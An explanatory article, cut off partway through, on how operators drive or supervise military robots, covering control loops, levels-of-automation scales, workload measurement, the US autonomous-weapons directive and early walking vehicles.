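# Direct and supervisory control of military robots: operator workload, machine autonomy and reliability

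## What is the difference between driving a robot and supervising it?

Military robots are machines that do military work with no one on board. They include uncrewed aircraft and ground robots that move on wheels, tracks or legs. Armed forces use them to scout, carry loads, attack targets and deal with bombs. The person controlling a robot, called its operator, can do so in two broad ways. Under direct control, the operator continuously commands the robot's movements, as a driver does in a car. Engineers also call this teleoperation when the operator is at a distance. Under supervisory control, a computer controls the robot's movements from moment to moment, while the operator sets a goal, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong.

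Operating a robot often involves both driving and supervising it. Control engineers use the idea of a loop to describe more exactly what the operator does and what the machine does.

### Loops inside loops

A control loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding, acting and sensing again. A thermostat, for example, measures the room temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The person or machine that compares and decides "closes" the loop.

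A robot runs several control loops at once, one inside another. Suppose a tracked bomb-disposal robot with an arm and gripper is driving down a corridor to a closed door. In the innermost loop, a small controller at each motor compares the measured angle or speed with the commanded one and adjusts the current, typically hundreds of times a second. The next loop controls vehicle motion by turning the two tracks at the right speeds to hold a heading. The third loop handles navigation, which includes choosing a route and getting round a box on the floor. The outermost loop is the mission, which includes deciding whether this is the right door and whether anyone should open it. Each loop sets the target for the one inside it and runs more slowly, so a mission decision may stand for many minutes.

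Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, describe uncrewed aircraft in much the same way, using a three-loop model from earlier work by Cummings and colleagues. The inner loop is flight control, the middle loop is navigation, and the outer loop is management of the mission and the payload (the camera or other equipment on board). Flight control is the most critical loop and also the most demanding for a person, because keeping an aircraft stable takes so much attention. An operator looking after several aircraft therefore has to leave flight control and routine navigation to the automation. Checking the machine's health is part of all three loops.

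### Who closes which loop

Even under direct control, electronics close the robot's motor loops, for example by regulating motor current. The operator closes all the outer loops by watching the video and continuously correcting the tracks or the arm. Under supervisory control, the computer also closes the motion loop, and often the navigation loop, while the operator still directs the mission.

Johnston, Alberts and colleagues make the same distinction in *Manipulator Autonomy for EOD Robots* (EOD is explosive ordnance disposal, or bomb disposal). A teleoperator has to respond constantly and rapidly, which takes full attention. Once the robot completes some of the lower-level actions by itself, the person still oversees and intervenes, but much less often. These engineers worked for a contractor that built such systems with Navy and Army funding, so their remarks on how easy the systems are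 to use call for some skepticism, but the definition doesn't depend on those remarks.

*Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, traces the term "supervisory control" to an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. Under the report's strict definition, the computer closes a loop through its own sensors and the outside world, while a person sets the starting conditions and makes occasional adjustments. A looser definition also covers a computer that only translates commands into detailed motions, or raw data into a readable display, without checking the result against the world.

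Driving a robot and supervising it can look identical to the operator, as Sheridan and Hennessy point out, because the operator sees and acts only through the computer. The difference matters when a robot has to grasp a door handle. One robot closes its gripper on the handle, while another closes it where the handle should be, and both may report that they have finished.

### Sharing control and trading it

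Shared control and traded control lie between driving and supervising. In shared control, the person and the computer act on the same movement at the same time, while in traded control they take turns.

The mildest kind of sharing is safeguarding, in which the robot carries out the operator's commands unless its sensors detect a hazard. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) counts this as shared control. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of teleoperated ground robots, puts it in a separate category because the robot blocks bad commands but does not work out better ones.

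Fuller sharing blends the two sets of commands. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes direct blending as a combination of both through an "arbitration function", of which the simplest is a weighted average:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,u_h + \alpha\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the operator's command, $u_r$ is the computer's, and $\alpha$ is the computer's share of control, from 0 (the operator drives) to 1 (the computer drives). If the operator steers to the right of the box in the corridor and the computer steers to the left, averaging their commands equally sends the robot straight into it. Some designs avoid this by solving an optimisation problem instead, for example one that alters the operator's command only when a collision would otherwise be inevitable.

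In traded control, the robot takes over a whole part of the job for a while and then gives it back. *EOD Robot Operator Assist*, a Navy-funded system from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC), let an operator hand over the driving. The operator picked a target on a touch screen and the robot drove itself there, using a small scanning laser at the front to detect obstacles.

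*Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) compared two ways of controlling a simulated telepresence robot, a wheeled robot used for video calls. In one, the robot blended the user's joystick input with its own driving. In the other, it drove itself until the user pressed a button to take over. The outcomes were similar. A single study of a simulated civilian robot settles little for bomb disposal, but it does give anyone who wants the more complex arrangement the job of showing that it works better.

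Feng and colleagues treat all these modes as points on a continuum, and a robot may move along it during one job. Other researchers have divided the continuum into numbered levels of automation.

### Opening the door

Doors are a good test because opening one is much harder for a robot than it looks. The gripper has to follow the handle as it turns and then the door as it swings, while the vehicle underneath also moves. Schoenfeld, Parrington and von Muehlen (2008), in *Door breaching robotic manipulator*, noted that the military robots of the time had strong, inflexible arms for rough outdoor work, and that a door posed "prohibitively difficult control challenges" for both robot and operator. Part of their solution was a special door-opening attachment.

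At the lowest level of control, the operator commands the robot joint by joint. The PackBot, a common tracked bomb-disposal robot, has had an arm with five degrees of freedom, meaning five independent ways to move. To push the gripper straight forward, the operator has to turn several joints together, working out the right proportions mentally and judging distance from a flat video picture. The robot needs only to measure its joint angles and send back images.

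Johnston and colleagues moved that geometry into the computer with a mode they call "fly the gripper". The operator pushes a joystick in the direction the gripper should travel. The software starts from a formula that gives the gripper's position $p$ for any set of joint angles $\theta$, that is, $p = f(\theta)$. Differentiating the formula gives

$$v = J(\theta)\,\dot{\theta}$$

where $v$ is the gripper's velocity, $\dot{\theta}$ is the set of joint speeds, and $J$, the Jacobian matrix, records how far a small turn of each joint moves the gripper in each direction. The operator supplies $v$, so the software has to run the equation backwards, which it does with a "pseudo-inverse" of the matrix: $\dot{\theta} = J^{+}v$. Since $J$ changes as the arm moves, the robot has to keep reading its joint angles. None of this involves the door. The operator still finds the knob and steers to it by eye,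 which makes this supervisory control only in Sheridan and Hennessy's looser sense.

The next step up is a command such as "align gripper with door knob". Jorgen Pedersen, founder of the robotics company RE2, used that example in the early 2010s when he told Army Technology that operators would be giving such commands well before they could say "open the door". To carry out the command, the robot needs the knob's position in three dimensions. In Johnston and colleagues' version, a stereo camera or laser scanner builds a 3D model of the scene and the operator clicks on the target. A click on a flat screen gives only a line of sight, so the software follows that line until it first meets a surface in the model, and sends the gripper there. If the model has a hole where a shiny knob should be, the line continues to the door behind it, and the gripper goes to the wrong place. The operator now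 points and checks instead of steering. In Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Manipulator Coordination*, another Navy project, a click also made the robot drive up to the object before reaching out and grabbing it.

By 2015 two researchers, Axelrod and Huang, had a PackBot that could open a door and drive through it with some help from an operator. According to *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026), the operator drove the robot to a starting position, told the software what type of door and handle it faced, and confirmed that it had found the handle. The robot then did the rest. Starting a metre away, it took 63 seconds to get through a push door with a knob and 128 seconds for a pull door with one. If a pull door had a spring closer, the robot held it open with a flipper, one of its small auxiliary tracks, while the gripper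 let go and took a new hold. The software ran on a laptop tethered to the robot.

*Video2DoorTraversal* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows what a robot has to do to "open the door". The robot is a civilian research machine with wheels on its legs and a six-joint arm. It has two depth cameras (cameras that measure distance at each pixel), one facing forward and one at the wrist. Using the two depth images and the robot's readings of its own state, the onboard software continually issues nine commands: forward speed, turning speed, six joint commands and one for the gripper. With these commands, the robot approaches the door, grips and turns the handle, pushes the door open and passes through in about 13 seconds. The team trained the software on simulated copies of real doors, each made from a phone video. It succeeded in 96.57% of attempts on five real doors and 80.95% on similar doors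 that were new to it.

The system opens only push doors, and it fails almost one time in five on unfamiliar ones, so a bomb-disposal operator would have to stay ready to step in. The software also does not check whether someone has attached a booby-trap wire to the other side of the handle.

### What is left for the operator

Thomas Sheridan, the engineer who did most to define the field, divides the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory review, lists them in their usual order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

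The operator plans before the robot moves, deciding which door to use and where the robot should stop once it is through. The operator then teaches the computer by putting the plan into a form it can execute. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), an essay on the period from 1940 to 1985, describes teaching as specifying goals and constraints, typically as if-then rules. A useful rule here would be "if the handle does not turn, stop and back away". Next, the operator monitors whether the handle turns and the door opens. If the gripper slips off, the operator intervenes by halting the sequence and placing the gripper by hand. Afterwards, the operator learns from the failure that this gripper slips on round knobs, so the next plan should call for a different grip.

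Monitoring can be slow. When Porat and colleagues had five experienced operators assess the health of uncrewed aircraft by comparing 13 readings with a paper checklist, checking one aircraft took about five minutes.

According to Sheridan and Hennessy, the supervisor's roles repeat in three loops. The shortest alternates between monitoring and small adjustments, a longer one leads from intervention back to new instructions, and the longest leads from learning back to planning. An operator who doubts the robot will spend extra time checking it, whether or not the doubt is justified. If the checking takes too much time, the operator will do better to drive the robot directly.

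Giving a robot goals instead of controlling its joints frees the operator's hands and attention for other tasks. It also makes the mission depend on accurate sensors and sound software decisions.

### Measuring workload and awareness

Researchers describe the effect on the operator in terms of workload and situation awareness. Workload is how much of a person's limited mental and physical capacity a task takes up. Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator with a low workload can still have poor situation awareness, because someone with nothing to do may stop following events.

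The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s. After the task, the operator rates six factors from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how well they think they performed. In the full version, the operator also picks which factor in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor is picked is its weight $w_i$, and the overall score is $\frac{1}{15}\sum w_i r_i$, where $r_i$ are the ratings. Many researchers skip the pairs and take a plain average. Both versions rely on the operator's memory and give one score for the whole task, so thirty frantic seconds at the door handle may barely affect the score if the other ten minutes were calm.

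A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter gives the operator a second job, such as mental arithmetic, and counts the correct answers. If the count drops when the operator switches from clicking on the knob to moving the arm joint by joint, then joint-by-joint control uses more capacity. However, the second job can interfere with the main one. Crandall and colleagues used this interference to draw the operator's attention away from a robot, so that they could measure how its performance fell with neglect and recovered when the operator came back. In their conceptual sketch, the performance of a teleoperated robot drops almost vertically as soon as the operator looks away.

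Physiological sensors measure heart rate, pupil size or the brain's electrical activity while the operator works. They record continuously without interrupting the operator, but the signals also change for reasons other than workload, such as when pupils widen in a dim room.

The best-known way to measure situation awareness is to stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and question the operator. The experimenter might ask where the gripper is relative to the handle, whether the door is locked or only stiff, and what the door will do when the gripper lets go. The experimenter then checks the answers against the simulator's record. Researchers can't pause a live bomb-disposal job, so in the field they have to ask short questions while the operator works, which uses up some of the attention they are trying to measure.

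## How are the levels of control defined?

Researchers who measure an operator's workload also need to describe how much of the job the machine is doing. Many use a scale of levels of automation, on which each step up gives more of the task to the machine. The best-known scale has ten levels. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published it in 1978 in a report for the US Navy on undersea robots.

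### Ten levels for work under the sea

In the 1970s, undersea work was moving deeper than divers could safely go. Deeper dives required longer decompression, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. A remotely controlled submersible was cheaper than a crewed one because it needed no pressure hull or air supply for a crew, but its arms were clumsy and its operator often saw little in murky water. Radio waves barely penetrate seawater, so a vehicle without a cable had to communicate by sound. Sound travels through the sea at about 1,500 metres a second, so an operator 1,500 metres above the vehicle would wait two seconds to see the result of any command. Factory-style fixed automation was unsuitable because many undersea jobs are different every time, and nobody knew how to build a robot that could do them alone. Sheridan's group proposed adding modest computer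 help and leaving the planning and judgment to a person.

T. L. Brooks, who worked in the same laboratory, was building a system of this kind called SUPERMAN. To take a nut off a bolt, the operator steered the arm to the nut once, pressed buttons to record the positions, and entered a short program. The arm then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled. If the force on the gripper was above a set value, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go, turned back and repeated the steps.

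Sheridan and Verplank's scale describes how a person and a computer can divide a decision within such a job. The table paraphrases the version in general use today, which Sheridan published in 2000 with the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens. The right-hand column applies the scale to deciding how a bomb-disposal robot should grip a door handle.

| Level | What the computer does | At the door handle |
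|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator chooses a grip and closes the gripper |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The screen shows every possible grip |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows three grips that suit this handle |
| 4 | Recommends one | The screen highlights the best grip |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves | The robot grips after the operator presses "yes" |
| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes it in time | The robot grips in five seconds unless the operator presses "stop" |
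| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The robot grips and then displays what it did |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if asked | The operator has to request the report |
| 9 | Acts, and reports if its software so determines | The operator may or may not get a report |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The operator has no part in it |

The biggest step is from level 5 to level 6, because if the operator is distracted, the robot does nothing at level 5 but acts at level 6. The steps from 7 to 9 are much smaller, since they change only what the operator hears about afterwards. The numbers therefore rank the levels, but the steps between them aren't equal, so an "average level" has no clear meaning.

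It can also be hard to say which level a machine is on. In the 1978 wording, level 1 meant that the person did the whole job before handing it to the computer to carry out. That fits the nut-removing arm, because the operator had worked out every step in advance. But the arm also repeated its cycle without waiting for approval, which looks more like level 7. Both answers are reasonable, because level 1 fits who made the plan and level 7 fits who carried it out.

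### Four functions, each with its own level

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens dealt with this problem in their 2000 paper by splitting a task into four functions:

- acquiring information, such as pointing a camera or scanning a room
- analysing it, such as recognising a handle or predicting where a vehicle is going
- deciding what to do
- acting on the decision

Each function has its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a whole machine is described by four levels instead of one. The ten-level scale mainly describes the third function, deciding. The three researchers acknowledged that the model was a simplification, since people often look, think and act at the same time.

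Axelrod and Huang's door-opening PackBot, which relied on its operator for a few early steps, is a good test case. The scores below compare it with a hypothetical unarmed patrol aircraft that flies a set route on autopilot. The aircraft's software marks vehicles in the video, and the operator chooses which one to follow. When fuel runs low, the aircraft turns for home unless the operator cancels the turn within 30 seconds. The scores are rough, and another assessor might rate some of them one step higher or lower.

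| Function | PackBot at the door | Patrol aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Medium: the robot scans the door, but the operator puts it in the right place | High: the aircraft flies the route and sweeps the camera |
| Analysing | Medium: the software finds the handle, and the operator identifies the door type and checks the handle | Medium: the software marks vehicles, and the operator works out what they are |
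| Deciding | Low: the operator chooses the door and when to open it | Low for which vehicle to follow, fairly high for when to go home |
| Acting | High: the robot turns the handle and drives through | High: the autopilot flies every leg |

On the ten-level scale, the PackBot rates about 5 because it proceeds once the operator approves the handle. The aircraft rates 3 for choosing a vehicle and 6 for turning home. Giving each machine a single score could put both at 5 and hide how differently they fail. A PackBot operator who picks the wrong door type sees the robot pull at a door that needs a push. But if the aircraft's software fails to mark a truck, the operator never learns that there was a decision to make.

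The 2000 paper also gives designers a method for choosing levels. A designer proposes a level for each function and considers how it would affect the operator's workload, awareness and skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the levels accordingly. In *Humans and Autonomy*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) draw from the paper the practical rule that filtering information is a good candidate for automation, while choosing an action with serious consequences usually needs a person's oversight.

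### Military scales

Armed forces and their laboratories have developed other scales, and several already existed when a NATO research group, HFM-170, studied how one person could supervise multiple uncrewed vehicles.

Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a British scheme designed for fast-jet cockpits, runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 0 the pilot does everything. At level 1 the computer gives advice on request, and at level 2 it gives advice unprompted. At level 3 it acts on the advice if the pilot authorises it, and at level 4 it acts unless the pilot revokes the action. At level 5 the computer acts by itself, but the pilot can still interrupt, so PACT has no equivalent of Sheridan and Verplank's level 10. The pilot sets the level separately for each task, so the computer might manage the fuel at level 5 while only advising on weapons.

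PACT grades the computer's authority, whereas the US Air Force Research Laboratory's Autonomous Control Levels, from the early 2000s, grade an uncrewed aircraft's capabilities. A very capable aircraft could still have an operator who approves every turn. The Air Force levels run from 0, a remotely piloted aircraft, to 10, full autonomy. An aircraft at level 1 can fly a preplanned mission, one at level 4 can adapt to faults and unexpected events, and one at level 5 can coordinate with other aircraft in real time.

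The US National Institute of Standards and Technology led work on Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework that scores a robot on how little it depends on people, how complex its mission is, and how difficult its surroundings are. A robot that needs no help in an empty corridor gets the same score for independence as one that needs no help in a street full of rubble, but a lower score for its surroundings. Scoring the surroundings makes the comparison fairer, but it takes much more work because people have to agree on how to measure their difficulty.

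NATO's STANAG 4586, a standard for the ground stations that control uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels by how much of an aircraft a station can control, not by how autonomous the aircraft is. At level 1 the station receives the aircraft's pictures indirectly, at level 3 it controls the camera, at level 4 it also controls the flight, and at level 5 it can also launch and land the aircraft.

A level thus means little unless the speaker also names the scale, because "Level 4" has at least four meanings. It can describe a computer that recommends one option, a computer that acts unless the pilot objects, an aircraft that copes with its own faults, or a ground station with control of the flight. Some individual machines also have their own lists, such as the operating modes of the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle, a six-legged walking machine of the 1980s.

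Levels can also change during a mission. Barnes and colleagues distinguish three arrangements by who makes the change. In an adaptive system, software monitors the situation or the operator's mental state and takes over functions in an emergency or when the operator is overloaded, under rules the operator agreed to before the mission. In an adjustable system, the operator decides when to hand work over, often by calling a "play", which is a ready-made routine. In a mixed-initiative system, the operator and the software share decisions as they go along, and either may start a change. A specification with one fixed level for the whole mission can't describe any of these arrangements.

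### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate about armed robots mostly uses three phrases instead of numbered levels. A person is "in the loop" if the machine waits for their approval before it acts, and "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person who can't intervene, or isn't watching, is "out of the loop". For any single decision, levels 1 to 5 put the person in the loop and level 6 puts them on it. At levels 7 to 10, the person is on the loop only if they can halt an action that has already begun.

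In phrases such as "in the loop" and "out of the loop", the loop is usually the decision to use force, though it is often confused with the motor, motion and navigation loops inside the robot. If an aircraft navigates entirely by itself but can't fire without approval, its operator is out of the navigation loop but still in the loop on attacks. Psychologists also use "out of the loop" for an operator who has lost track of events, which can easily happen even to someone with a working stop button.

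An operator's level of control can change over time. Barnes and colleagues describe a missile-defence arrangement in which the operator can override the automation until a critical moment, after which the system fires automatically. The operator moves from on the loop to out of the loop, perhaps within seconds. The override can prevent a mistake only if the operator spots it in the time allowed. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, counts the US Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War, among the disasters caused by excessive autonomy.

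### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and reissued as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons, including remotely operated armed vehicles, but not unarmed bomb-disposal robots or patrol aircraft, however autonomous they are.

The directive uses categories rather than a numbered scale. A weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human input. This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can stop. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. In terms of the four functions, the test is who decides on the target, regardless of how well the machine flies, sees or steers.

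The directive puts proposals for autonomous weapons through a rigorous senior review, with some exemptions, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It doesn't ban these weapons or require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. CSIS pointed out before the 2023 reissue that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

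The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Garamone (2023) adds in a Pentagon news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Senior officials have to review an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before units receive it. Barnes and colleagues quote several provisions on design and testing from the 2012 version. Operators need controls they can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, and a clear way to switch functions on and off. If a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle loses its communications link, it must not pick new targets by itself.

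The word "appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. A commander who approves a target area an hour in advance and an operator who approves each shot could both claim to have exercised human judgment. The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be just as vague. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons capable of running autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine tells soldiers to use them that way. A change of orders could therefore reclassify such a weapon with no change to its hardware.

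A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that, so the 2023 wording may change. Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum, concerned that a hasty revision could reduce testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. Over the summer a Senate committee approved a bill that would make the central requirement more specific. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, weapons would need provision for human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, a fail-safe return to manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how the system selected its targets. Engineers can test for most of these, but not for the 2023 directive's "appropriate" standard.

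CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should be changed to include any software able to select and engage targets without a person. People tend to apply the current definition to the drone or the munition, but the choice of target is moving into software that combines sensor data from many sources and assigns targets to the nearest weapon. In terms of the four-function model, if one program analyses and decides while a separate drone only acts, inspecting the drone will reveal very little autonomy.

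### The argument over levels

Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the ten levels "more seriously than were expected", according to Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland. By then engineers were treating the levels as steps towards full autonomy, the top of the scale.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, objected to this use in 2012. It called levels of autonomy attractive but "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development roadmap, and advised the Pentagon to stop arguing about how to define them. The board reasoned that a level describes the computer, whereas designers need to plan the joint work of people and computers, which shifts from one phase of a mission to the next. It wanted designers to ask which decisions belong to whom in the chain of command, how this changes during the mission, and what they give up with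 each choice. Robin Murphy, the roboticist who co-chaired the study, had already helped formulate a law stating that any deployed robot will fall short of its target level of autonomy and will lack the means to coordinate with the people who have to make up the difference.

That argument is strong against writing "level 8 by 2030" into a plan, but much weaker against using levels to describe a single decision. The Pentagon kept sorting weapons into classes after 2012 because officials have to know which proposals need a senior review, and the board's three questions don't give a yes-or-no answer.

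Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues made a more basic objection. Scales of levels treat a task as something to divide between person and machine, but the two usually depend on each other even when only one is doing the work. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to go through a job step by step and work out what each side needs from the other, including whether the operator can see what the robot is doing, predict what it will do next, and redirect it. For the PackBot, this would mean marking where the software has located the handle and letting the operator drag the marker to the right spot, instead of offering only "yes" and "no". Both designs are level 5, but only the movable marker lets the operator fix a small error without taking over the arm.

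The Florida group used the method to prepare for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a Pentagon-funded contest in which robots had to drive, open a door and turn a valve. The group came second in the 2015 final. The result shows that the method works in practice, but not that it beats designing by levels, because the teams differed in so many other ways. The method also leaves a legal question open. An analysis of who depends on whom helps an engineer design the system, but a commander still needs to know whether the weapon can fire without permission.

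Shneiderman objects that a single scale implies that the person must lose whatever control the computer gains. He instead uses two axes, one for automation and one for human control, and recommends aiming high on both for complex tasks that people don't fully understand. Airbags and pacemakers are high on automation and low on human control because a person has no time to react. Piano playing is high on human control and low on automation, and a landmine is low on both.

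The "fly the gripper" mode on bomb-disposal robots supports this view. The computer works out how to move the joints, so automation goes up, and the operator can position the gripper more easily than before. For a single decision, though, giving the robot more authority does leave the operator with less. If a robot may grip the handle without approval, the operator no longer has sole authority over that action, and a better display doesn't restore it. Shneiderman is right about whole machines, but Sheridan and Verplank's scale still correctly describes who has the final say on a particular action. Shneiderman also reads the four-function model as one more push towards full automation, which is unfair because the paper advised caution about automating risky decisions.

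The critics also disagree with each other. Johnson and colleagues want designers to treat the robot as a partner in joint activity, and Barnes and colleagues write of human-agent teams. Shneiderman rejects this language because he thinks that computers should support people and that clear human responsibility leads to better designs. Yet Barnes and colleagues come close to his position when they warn that "autonomy" is a misleading word for combat systems, since all of them remain under ultimate human control. They compare the software to a soldier under a commander.

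Wickens defended the stages and levels in 2017, arguing that the model had given researchers a common way to describe automation. They could therefore pool experiments on very different machines and look for patterns in how people perform when the automation works and when it fails. This is a convincing defence of the model for research, because without an agreed description of what the computer was doing, an experiment on a drone would be almost impossible to compare with one on a tracked robot. It doesn't resolve Johnson and colleagues' objection, because two designs with identical profiles can still differ in how easily the operator can see and correct a mistake.

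The scales work best when applied to one function at a time, with the scale named and the decision spelled out. A manufacturer can learn very little from "The robot shall be level 6." The requirement "The robot may close its gripper five seconds after displaying the chosen grip, unless the operator cancels" is also level 6, but it is specific enough for an engineer to build, a tester to check, and the operator to know what will happen if they look away.

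## Why could walking machines not be driven leg by leg?

Designers of walking machines had less choice than designers often have about how much to automate, because a person struggles to control every leg for long. In the 1960s General Electric (GE) built the US Army a four-legged truck whose driver moved all the legs by hand and foot. In the 1980s Ohio State University built a six-legged vehicle whose driver could simply steer while computers moved the legs.

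### The Walking Truck

The Army wanted a vehicle that could carry half a ton over steep, rough ground, push through dense vegetation and step over fallen trees, according to *AT-AT Boy!*, an article on GE's website (Kellner and Keller, 2020). Legs suit such ground because they need only separate footholds, while wheels need a continuous path. In *Legged Robots*, Raibert (1986) gives the example of a ladder, which legged animals can climb but wheeled vehicles can't.

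GE began by studying a two-legged machine with legs about 12 feet (3.7 metres) long. Macpherson (1962), in *Feasibility Study of a Levered Vehicle (Part I)*, described the operator as the machine's "primary control component". The machine would copy the operator's leg movements and pass back some of the force on its feet, so the operator could feel the ground. Macpherson thought people could adapt to this, since many walk well on artificial legs and people in GE's laboratory quickly learned to balance on nine-foot stilts. But nobody knew how far the machine could depart from normal walking before the operator lost control, and only tests on a full-size machine could show this. Thomas Sheridan, later co-author of the ten-level scale, was one of two academics who reviewed the work.

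The machine GE went on to build under the engineer Ralph Mosher had four legs, stood 11 feet (3.4 metres) tall and weighed 3,000 pounds (1.4 tonnes). The driver moved the front legs by hand and the rear legs by foot, using handles and pedals connected to hydraulics. The machine had no computer. A leg needs at least three degrees of freedom to follow uneven ground while the body moves smoothly, so four legs need twelve. McGhee and Waldron (1984), in *An Experimental Study of an Ultra-Mobile Vehicle for Off-Road Transportation*, point out that most wheeled vehicles have one powered degree of freedom and most tracked vehicles have two.

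When a leg pushed against something, the driver felt the resistance in their own matching arm or leg. The controls were sensitive enough for the truck to shove a jeep aside or rest a foot on a light bulb without breaking it. After about 20 hours of training, Mosher could handle the machine with what Raibert calls "surprising agility". Films show it walking at about 8 km/h and climbing a stack of railway sleepers.

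### Fifteen minutes at the controls

Mosher (1969), in *Exploring the Potential of a Quadruped*, wrote that tests had "proved the feasibility of walking machines" and that the operator could easily imagine the walking truck as an extension of their own limbs. Yet the same abstract mentions plans for "preliminary testing to show maneuvering capability", which suggests that much of the testing needed to prove feasibility had not yet been done.

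Later accounts are less favorable. Hackaday's *Quadruped Military Vehicles From Back In The Day* (2011) reports that the Army found drivers needed a mental break after 15 minutes. *GE Walking Truck 1968* (2012), a page on a robot-history website, gives about the same figure and attributes the limit to the stress of coordinating four legs. Both appeared more than forty years after the tests and neither cites a test report, so the exact number is uncertain.

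There is better evidence for the fatigue itself. McGhee and Waldron, writing much closer to the time, reported that drivers needed long training and tired after a "relatively short working period". They were the engineers behind Ohio State's computer-controlled vehicle, so they had an interest in the truck's failings. GE had no such interest, but its *This Truck Was Made For Walking* (2014) also concluded that the machine was too hard to control. Mosher's claim is compatible with the complaints, because he had shown that a well-trained engineer could do impressive things with the truck for a few minutes, while the Army needed soldiers to drive it for hours.

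Driving the truck was hard work. For each step, the driver had to take the weight off one leg, lift it, swing it forward, find a foothold and load the leg again, while the other three legs held the truck up and pushed it forward together. Then the driver had to do the same with the next leg. People walk on two legs with little conscious thought, but few have practised walking on four, with their hands as the front feet. Some of the fatigue may also have been muscular. Macpherson's plan for the two-legged machine called for peak forces of 25 to 50 pounds on the operator, enough to make the ground easy to feel but also to tire an arm.

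The driver wasn't the truck's only problem. It used so much hydraulic oil that it needed an outside supply, and it wasted energy. Engineers compare vehicles by their specific resistance,

$$\varepsilon = \frac{P}{WV}$$

where $P$ is the engine's power output, $W$ the vehicle's weight and $V$ its speed. A lower number means a cheaper journey. McGhee and Waldron's report ranks the GE truck very poorly on this measure, and a better driver could not have changed that. Even so, a more efficient truck would still have worn its drivers out.

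### Giving the legs to a computer

Around 1970, engineers began trying to have a computer coordinate the legs while the driver controlled only the route, speed and heading. In 1977, two six-legged laboratory machines walked this way, one at Ohio State and one in Moscow. A cable connected each to its computer. The Ohio State Hexapod had 18 electric motors and covered only a few metres a minute.

Its successor was the Adaptive Suspension Vehicle (ASV), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA funded. The design was 5 metres long, weighed about 2.6 tonnes and ran on a motorcycle engine. The vehicle was crewed, with the operator in a cab at the front, but it divided the work between person and computer much as later walking robots do.

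Computer control also gave the designers more freedom in choosing the number of legs. They wanted the vehicle to be stable at every moment, even if it stopped mid-step, which takes at least three feet on the ground. Suppose a leg takes a fixed time $t$ to swing forward, and each foot then pushes the body forward by a distance $S$. If each foot spends a fraction $\beta$ of the walking cycle on the ground, the vehicle's speed is

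$$V = \frac{S}{t}\cdot\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}$$

A four-legged machine can lift only one foot at a time, so $\beta$ is at least 0.75 and the top speed is a third of $S/t$. A six-legged machine can lift three, which lowers $\beta$ to 0.5 and triples the top speed to $S/t$. But it has 18 joints, and controlling 12 had exhausted the Walking Truck's drivers.

### From joystick to joint

The driver of the ASV steers with a joystick that has three axes, for forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. To start a gentle turn, the driver pushes the joystick forward and twists it slightly, and one of the onboard computers reads all three axes.

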